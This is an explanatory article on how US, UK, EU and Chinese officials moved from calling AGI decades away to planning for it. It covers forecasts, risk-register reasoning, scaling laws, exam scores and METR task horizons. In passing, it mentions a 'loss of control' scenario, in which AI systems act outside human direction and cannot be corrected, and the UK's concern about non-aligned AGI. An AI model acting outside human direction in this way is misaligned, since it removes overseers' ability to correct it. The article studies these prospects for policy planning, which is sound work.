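# How governments came to treat artificial general intelligence as a near-term possibility

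## What does it mean for a government to plan for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In 2016, official documents put such systems decades away. By 2026, laws, budgets, scenario exercises and heads of government treated them as something that might arrive within a few years. This change took different forms in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. It is easy to misread because "planning for AGI" can mean anything from a paragraph in a discussion paper to a committee of generals with a statutory deadline, and because a government can plan for AGI without expecting it.

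### The terms and their thresholds

Human-level AI is the older and looser name for the same threshold, common in surveys and in official papers from before 2023. Superintelligence lies further out: AI that far surpasses people in all domains. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the phrase in a recent US document implies nothing about capability.)

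In 2023, the UK government's preferred term was "frontier AI". *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), from the Government Office for Science, applied it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve. Models at the frontier in October 2023 are now well behind the leading ones, and some models will qualify as frontier AI whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. EU legislators chose a criterion that is easier to measure. They presume "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

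Small differences in wording change what counts as AGI. METR, a group that tests AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a system that matches or outperforms people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In the U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill on defence planning, Senator Mike Rounds defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The definition in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) ranges from "as good as" people to better than the sharpest minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are two different standards.

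Whether a definition of AGI says "most" or "every" matters when a system's abilities are uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the US research organisation RAND, considers a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains. Such a system might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20%. It would already have a good claim to be AGI under Rounds's wording, but not under the commission's stricter wording.

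Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues review a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. They interpret the second question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which may account for part of the gap. But they also report that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by ten to 15 years. The terms are hard to use consistently even within their own study, which describes the survey's first target once as beating people at every task and once as doing most human professions as well as a typical person, a much easier standard to meet.

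A predicted date for AGI can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, so officials need to know which event a forecast refers to. In wargames on AGI in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they had in mind and how much warning they thought they had.

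### Forecasts, planning assumptions and rhetoric

A forecast of AGI, or "timeline", is best stated as the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date, such as a 50% chance by 2047. Events can eventually provide evidence for or against the forecast, at least if the forecaster has said what would qualify as AGI. The forecast does not specify what a government should do.

A planning assumption is a proposition that an organisation acts on when it sets budgets, laws or contingency plans, whether or not it thinks the proposition more likely than not. Military planners define the idea most explicitly. Marshall, writing in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, quotes joint doctrine, which describes an assumption as a supposition "assumed to be true in the absence of facts". Subordinate commanders work from their headquarters' assumptions until someone disproves them, though they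 should challenge any that look unrealistic. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* quotes a version that also requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and "essential for planning to continue". An assumption must therefore be plausible, but it doesn't need a probability above one half.

British civil planners do something similar with the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office, which runs the UK's National Risk Register, describes these scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Departments agree on the scenario before assessing its likelihood and impact, according to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The current pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. This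 gives hospitals and employers a figure to plan around, though officials say the real share could be higher or lower.

Rhetoric is language meant to move an audience, whether to alarm it, reassure it or win its money. It may be sincere and may turn out to be correct, but it gives no probability that can be checked against events and commits nobody to spend anything. Race framing, which presents advanced AI chiefly as a contest between states that must be won, is often rhetoric in this sense, because a politician can call for winning the race without any view on when it ends.

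The same statement can belong to any of the three categories. A minister who says AGI may arrive by 2030 might be passing on an adviser's estimate of 20%, explaining why the department has set aside money for that possibility, or pressing for votes. Asking how likely the minister thinks it is, and then what money has been budgeted for it, usually shows which. The categories overlap, since forecasts can influence events. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, and so may hasten AGI's arrival.

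### Why plan for something unlikely?

Suppose a finance ministry plans its spending seven years ahead, and its advisers estimate a 3% chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that all seven years pass without AGI is 0.97^7, or about 81%, so the chance that it arrives within those seven years is about 19%. If the advisers' estimate were 10% a year, the chance would be 1 − 0.90^7, or about 52%.

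Both rates are plausible. If the yearly chance were constant, the survey median of 2047 would imply a little under 3% a year from 2023, and the survey's later median of 2116 would imply about 0.75%. Sarma and colleagues put the median on the public forecasting platform Metaculus at about 2033 as of early 2026, which implies roughly 10% a year, though for a target less demanding than many definitions of AGI. A constant yearly chance is a simplification, and anyone who expects investment to peak and then fall would put more of the probability early, but it is good enough to show why the wording matters.

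The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts non-malicious risks into five bands by their likelihood over five years. The table compares the three yearly rates with those bands to show how large the rates are. Its last column gives the loss that preparation would have to avert to pay for itself on average over the seven-year budget, as a multiple of the cost of preparation.

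| Yearly chance of AGI | Within seven years | Within five years | Matching UK band | Break-even loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 5% | 4% | 1–5% | about 20 times the cost |
| 3% | 19% | 14% | 5–25% | about 5 times the cost |
| 10% | 52% | 41% | over 25% | about twice the cost |

The UK Government places a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen in the middle band. In 2025 officials also placed severe space weather there, a hazard that the National Audit Office notes has been on the register since 2011. Britain even plans for a total failure of the electricity network, which the same officials call highly unlikely. They do not place AI's evolving impact in these bands, because they class it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assess it by a separate method. By ordinary civil-contingency standards, a 19% chance is ample reason to plan, and a government that plans on that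 basis can say without contradiction that it does not expect AGI within the budget.

Preparing for AGI is worthwhile on average when it costs less than p × L, where p is the probability of AGI and L is the loss that preparation would avert if AGI arrived. Nobody has a good estimate of L, and a large enough guess will justify almost any expense.

Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments for and against preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous capabilities may be in use without safeguards, and regulators will have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that invested early will still have gained technical staff, laboratories that can test models and a habit of monitoring them, all of which have other uses. But money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones, and premature rules can discourage an unknowable amount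 of research and entrench the large companies that can afford to comply. Officials tend to underweight these drawbacks because they are diffuse and slow to appear.

The objection is strong against strict early requirements that make sense only if AGI is near, but weak against testing capacity or a contingency plan that takes a few months of staff time. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, asked for contingency plans of this kind in Senate testimony. His *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) urged officials to work out in advance how they would respond to a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct them.

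Lead time further complicates the calculation. Larger unemployment insurance funds and retraining programmes take years to legislate, so a government that waits for mass job losses to start on them will have them too late. If AGI came in two years, much of what a ministry began today would not be ready, so L should count only the losses that preparation could avert in time.

### A scale of official commitment

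Official texts on AGI range from a dismissive aside to an appropriation. Six levels capture most of the range.

| Level | What officials do |
|---|---|
| 1. Dismissed as remote | Mention AGI in order to set it aside, typically as decades away |
| 2. Named as a possibility | State that AGI may come, or that nobody can rule it out, and assign no task |
| 3. Explored in scenarios | Work through futures that contain AGI or something close to it |
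| 4. Monitored by a dedicated body | Give a named team the standing job of tracking progress towards it |
| 5. Written into law, budgets or contingency plans | Oblige someone to act, spend or report |
| 6. Treated as the central expectation | Build ordinary plans, such as tax or pension projections, on its arrival |

The scale measures commitment rather than belief, so officials can move from the second level to the fifth without changing their probabilities if they come to think the subject deserves an office and a deadline. The sixth level, however, makes sense only for people who think AGI is more likely than not to arrive within the period of the plan. In the budget example, a 19% chance of AGI could justify a contingency fund but not a revenue projection that takes AGI for granted.

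One text can fit more than one level. In 2023, the Government Office for Science named AGI as a possibility and published five scenarios for 2030 alongside, but argued that focusing on AGI might not be productive because models could be dangerous well before reaching it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) fits both the fourth and fifth levels. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials and officers to make policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and to analyse the paths that might lead there.

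This requirement is legally binding but modest. The committee must meet once a quarter and report by 31 January 2027, and its authority expires at the end of that year. Congress did not define AGI in the section, so the committee can do all its work without anyone deciding what would count as AGI.

### Who speaks for a government?

The standing of a text depends on its author as well as its level. A head of government can set a direction and put ministries to work, but a speech does not have the force of law. Ministries issue policy, but they also issue papers that are not policy. In October 2023 the British government publicised its discussion paper on frontier AI in a press release in Rishi Sunak's name, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Yet the landing page for the paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023), carries a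 notice that the paper "does not represent government policy". It would be a mistake to quote the paper as the British state's forecast, or to treat it as a stray academic exercise when it had the prime minister's backing.

Intelligence agencies judge what is true or likely, and others decide how to respond. Their assessments are the closest thing to an official forecast, although much of what they write stays secret. In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, which need approval from the Parliament and the member states' ministers. In China, a Communist Party document may outrank one from a ministry.

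A legislator's proposal is not government policy until the legislature passes it. Rounds's bill of July 2025 would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI. The provision that Congress enacted that December has much the same membership and deadlines, but it gives the committee a vaguer name and does not define AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the act containing it as Public Law 119-60. Citing the bill as US policy would attribute to Congress a definition that it never enacted. Expert witnesses such as Mitre have even less claim to speak for the government, since they hold no office and a committee may ignore them.

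Advisory commissions cause the most confusion, because their names and seals look official. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which the trade outlet MeriTalk calls a "congressional advisory body", addressed its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) to the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the 32 recommendations in that year's report were requests to Congress. They are good evidence of what lawmakers were hearing in November 2024. Such recommendations become state policy only when Congress legislates on them or the executive branch adopts them.

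## What did governments say about human-level AI from 2016 to 2022?

Between 2016 and 2022, officials and their advisers in Washington and London mostly wrote about AGI as a distant prospect. They disagreed about whether it deserved any work in the meantime.

### The White House report of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, set out the Obama administration's view in October 2016. Its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades" and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (by 2036).

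The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the technology was far off. It also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument is reasonable for research grants but weaker for measures that take years to prepare and are useful only if AGI arrives.

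The same officials proposed to watch for signs of AGI. At workshops that year they asked researchers what would show that it was approaching. Some researchers suggested a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others suggested one method that could replace several, or progress on "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. The council recommended that an interagency subcommittee, whose members included the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon, track such milestones and report regularly to senior leaders. It warned that tracking progress would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

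On the scale of official commitment, the forecast belongs at the first level (dismissed as remote) and the monitoring plan is close to the fourth (monitored by a dedicated body). But the plan was only a recommendation, which is weak evidence that any monitoring took place, and the administration left office three months later.

Readers at the time disagreed about the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and noted the support for research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage comparing AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected the officials knew the comparison was an understatement and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

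### Blunter advice in 2017 and 2018

In January 2017, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, gave the Pentagon a more dismissive assessment in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Pentagon had asked them to explain recent advances in AI and how these might relate to AGI. They found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", which they described as a small research area with far more visibility than results. They wrote that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were "at best uninformed".

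This position is at the first level of the scale, although the advisers considered it self-evident that AGI would matter to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly. They also had a limited view of what companies were doing, because they had heard mainly from academics in unclassified briefings.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a similar position in *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses, but its report dealt almost entirely with narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. Several witnesses complained that sensational coverage of superintelligence distracted the public from nearer problems, and the committee judged the real risks and opportunities to be "far more mundane,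 yet still pressing". This position is also at the first level, although the committee spoke for parliamentarians, not ministers.

### Two texts from 2021

Some of the more urgent language about AI referred to AI as a whole rather than to AGI specifically. In the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* told Americans that they had "not yet grappled with" how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes AI as "a constellation of technologies". AI could transform an economy or an army without matching people at every task, so the chairs' warning does not show how committed the commission was to AGI.

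That September, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. The strategy gave no date or probability, and immediately turned to deepfakes, disinformation and cyber-attacks, which it said the government should consider "here and now".

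Under the strategy, the Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The government promised "more precise and timely" monitoring of progress in AI but didn't name a team to do it. These commitments put the strategy above the second level (named as a possibility) and just short of the fourth. Unlike the advice from JASON and the Lords, the strategy was government policy.

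Government statements did not move steadily from dismissal to concern. The White House was more specific about monitoring in 2016 than the British government was in 2021, though the British government was more willing to treat AGI as a danger in its own right.

### Why officials thought AGI was far off

The most technical reason was that AI's successes were narrow. The National Science and Technology Council said that developers seemed to need a separate method for each application, and that decades of attempts to extend these methods to general intelligence had made little headway. JASON made the same point about weapons, saying that an unmanned aircraft that could land on a carrier was "not even a small step" towards a machine that chose its own goals.

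This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it was weaker support for a claim about the next 20 years. JASON's list of deep learning's successes included Go, which people had long thought required general intelligence. The council acknowledged that recent progress had surprised experts. On one popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%.

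The council also recalled that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put AGI about 20 years away. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence described two "AI winters", in which disappointment followed excitement, and advised caution about the boom then under way.

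Past failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones, including pessimistic ones. The council cited a separate review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. By that standard, Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast deserved little confidence. The past failures may also be overstated. In a footnote, the Lords committee said the researcher Luke Muehlhauser had argued convincingly that some accounts exaggerate the hype of the 1960s, when many computer scientists made far more moderate predictions.

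Above all, officials deferred to experts. The White House cited a private-sector consensus, and the Lords relied on their witnesses. JASON quoted a panel of prominent researchers from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which looked ahead to 2030. The panel thought machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future.

### What researchers expected in 2016

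AI researchers did not agree closely on when AI would exceed human performance, according to a survey conducted a few months before the White House report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views may be more likely to answer such surveys. Respondents resembled non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, though the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

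Grace and colleagues' main question was when machines would be able to, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In one version, respondents named the years by which the probability of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the other, they gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

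The average probability reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in about 2061. Because this is an average of individual curves, a minority who expected such machines very soon could account for much of the early probability.

Respondents disagreed too widely for their views to be called a consensus. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. More senior or more cited researchers did not give systematically different dates. The survey also asked a subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically much the same question. Their answers were later, with a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. An American government that consulted mostly American-trained researchers would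 probably have heard later dates than the field as a whole gave.

No machine had met the survey's definition by the end of 2025, which is consistent with a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. If the chance was the same each year, that forecast implies a chance of nearly 6% over five years, just inside the 5–25% band of Britain's risk register.

### Did officials leave out the early dates?

Grace and colleagues released these figures in May 2017, too late for the White House or JASON to cite them. The White House used an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The council reported that half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

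That is hard to reconcile with the covering letter. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2040 would imply roughly a 40% chance in the 20 years to 2036, an outcome Holdren and Smith called "very unlikely". The figure would be lower if the yearly chance rose over time, but most of the 50% would have to fall after 2036 to fit their description. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard to meet than the White House's "broadly-applicable intelligence". The council also warned that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain.

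Even so, "at least decades" treats something close to the experts' midpoint as a minimum. The council did include earlier dates in a footnote, which gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now". But 2030 was only 14 years away, and the footnote gives no probability for that date.

The table compares the four texts that discuss AGI directly.

| Text | Level of commitment | Basis for its view | What its passage on AGI conveyed about timing |
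|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | 1 for the forecast, about 4 for the monitoring plan | Private-sector experts | "At least decades", with 2030 as the earliest date in a footnote |
| JASON, 2017 | 1 | Stanford study panel | No present signs of a revolution; unlikely in the near future |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | 1 | Witnesses | "Little to no progress" |
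| UK government, 2021 | Between 2 and 4 | None given | A "long term risk", with no date |

Only the White House even partly fits the suspicion that officials reported the median forecast and left out the chance that AGI would arrive much earlier. The others gave no median in these passages. The survey by Grace and colleagues was available to the Lords committee, but its members set AGI aside in their opening chapter without giving a date or a probability. Readers could learn from the committee that AGI was not imminent, but not whether the chance of it within a decade was one in ten or one in a thousand.

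### A signal in 2020

OpenAI's introduction of GPT-3 in 2020 was relevant to the White House's list of milestones. The language model could translate, answer questions and write fluent prose after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without retraining for each task. This resembled the transfer learning that researchers had described to officials in 2016, and one method now did work that had previously needed several. Respondents to the 2016 survey had not expected a machine to be able to write a high-school essay until 2026. OpenAI researchers also showed in 2020 that the errors of such models fell predictably as developers increased model size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

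An official could still reasonably think that AGI was decades away, because GPT-3 made elementary mistakes and a model that predicts text more accurately can't necessarily do a job. But it was harder to claim that every application needed its own method, which had been the main technical argument in 2016.

Britain's National AI Strategy, published 16 months after GPT-3, is the most likely place to find an official response to the model. It describes AI becoming "more general" and cites the speed of recent developments as a reason for closer monitoring. Officials may well have had GPT-3 in mind, but the passage on long-term risk mentions no model or research result and could have been written in almost any year of the previous decade.

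## What evidence made human-level AI look near?

In 2020, researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers spend more on training. This was the first serious challenge to the view that AGI was decades away.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how far off the predictions are on average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in training compute:

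L(C) ∝ C^−0.05

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. The relation holds if the developer also enlarges the model and its data in suitable proportions. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

A tenfold increase in computation yields only an 11% improvement, but it does so consistently. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 15 to 20 months. From these two trends, forecasters could make a rough estimate of how fast models would improve. OpenAI similarly predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

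Some skills, however, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which would make them hard to forecast even if loss followed a smooth curve. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which many of these jumps disappeared under finer scoring, so abilities may be more predictable than they first looked. But nobody has found a law that converts loss into the share of human work a model can do. Developers may also run out of high-quality public text, between 2026 and 2032 by one estimate in the same review.

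The British government's discussion paper on frontier AI cited scaling research in October 2023, when it argued that progress would probably continue.

### GPT-4's exam results

Exam results were easier for ministers to understand than loss curves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave the model's scores on dozens of tests written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this in about the top 10% of candidates. Its previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in about the bottom 10%. GPT-4 did much worse on some other tests. It scored two out of five on both Advanced Placement English exams, and its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces was in the bottom 5%.

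Eric Martínez disputed OpenAI's ranking of GPT-4 on the bar exam in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). OpenAI's figure was similar to the one GPT-4 would get when compared with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time candidates and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, the estimates fell to about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

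The correction changes GPT-4's rank but not its score, which was still a comfortable pass. A more basic problem is that the bar exam is designed for people, who can hardly pass it without acquiring other skills a junior lawyer needs. A model can pass without those skills, so the result was weak evidence that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% scored by human experts. But GPT-4 may have seen some of the test questions in training. Sarma and colleagues report that when one of the answer options was hidden, GPT-4 could supply it 57% of the time.

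A single model had improved on many unrelated exams at once. The British discussion paper listed high scores on school and undergraduate exams among frontier AI's capabilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers' expectations shifted at about the same time. Members of the team behind the 2016 survey asked AI researchers similar questions in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. In 2022 they received 738 replies, a 17% response rate, from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they widened the pool to six leading venues and received 2,778 replies.

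"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" compares forecasts from surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

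In 2016 the corresponding even-odds date was about 2061. Researchers' collective forecast barely changed over the next six years, despite GPT-3, and then moved 13 years closer in little more than one year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, though the wider pool of respondents may account for some of the shift.

A survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 is often cited as evidence against near-term AGI. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is a serious objection to forecasts that simply extend the scaling laws. But it does not show that respondents thought AGI was far away, since someone who expected a new method to produce it in 2028 could have given the same answer. It is also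 unclear what counts as a current approach. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers pass a check.

### Did other forecasting methods agree?

In its April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, written mainly for US policymakers, RAND found that forecasts from several methods had moved in the same direction. The review is not a government document, but it brings together the figures an official would probably have seen. The table gives central estimates from Sarma and colleagues.

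| Method | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task |
| The same surveys | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | Full automation of labour |
| Metaculus forecasting platform | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) | AGI under the platform's less demanding criteria |
| "Biological Anchors" model | About 2050 (2020) | About 2030 (with updated trends) | AI that transforms the economy |

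Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation would match the human brain's and projected when developers could afford it. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the projected date by decades.

Sarma and colleagues consider the agreement among methods a fairly robust sign of the direction of change, but they give specific dates their lowest rating for robustness. No forecaster has a track record on AGI, since it has not arrived, and success at short-term questions may not carry over to predicting it. Small teams built the influential forecasting models, which have had little independent testing.

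The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters read one another's work, and according to the review, their shared social networks can produce correlated errors. Three methods that all moved in response to the same product releases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. An official could reasonably have concluded that AGI before 2035 was a serious possibility, but not that 2033 was a better planning date than 2040. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) made a similar judgement for European policymakers, giving a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier.

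### METR's time horizons

Exam scores have a maximum, and the best models were soon close to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has no maximum. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Staff assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and usually take the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. They then run the model on each task six times and fit a curve to the results, which can be written as:

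P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability that a model succeeds at a task of length t, and β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". METR estimates h for successive models, plots it against their release dates and calculates how long it takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

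A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is shorter when a higher success rate is required. If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only two hours at 80%.

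The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses METR's measurements as evidence of progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Independent experts wrote the report, and the UK government published it.

### What an extrapolation shows

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes starting a forecast from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of about five hours. By the end of 2026, 13 months later, the horizon would reach about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months (5 × 2^(13/7)), or about 48 hours if it doubled every four months (5 × 2^(13/4)). In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of that year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

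The faster trend predicted later results better. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by February. In November, METR published new measurements on an expanded set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. RAND's review had said that agents might manage week-long projects as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration continued, and otherwise by the late 2020s.

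If a work week is 40 hours and a work year is 2,000, going from week-long to year-long software tasks takes between five and six doublings in task length. Models would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if each took seven months.

Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because nobody knows what horizon AGI would require. Forecasters have had to guess the required horizon even for the narrower goal of automating programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because any finite horizon might be insufficient.

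### Objections to the time-horizon measure

Estimates of the best models' time horizons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Long tasks are expensive to test on people. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

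*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to more able people, which would bias the doubling time, and the analysis could not rule this out. On this evidence, the growth rate is more reliable than any model's exact horizon.

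Doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for extending the early trend. It explains less of the growth since o3, because difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes.

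The most important objection for AGI is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them had no more background knowledge than a new employee. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

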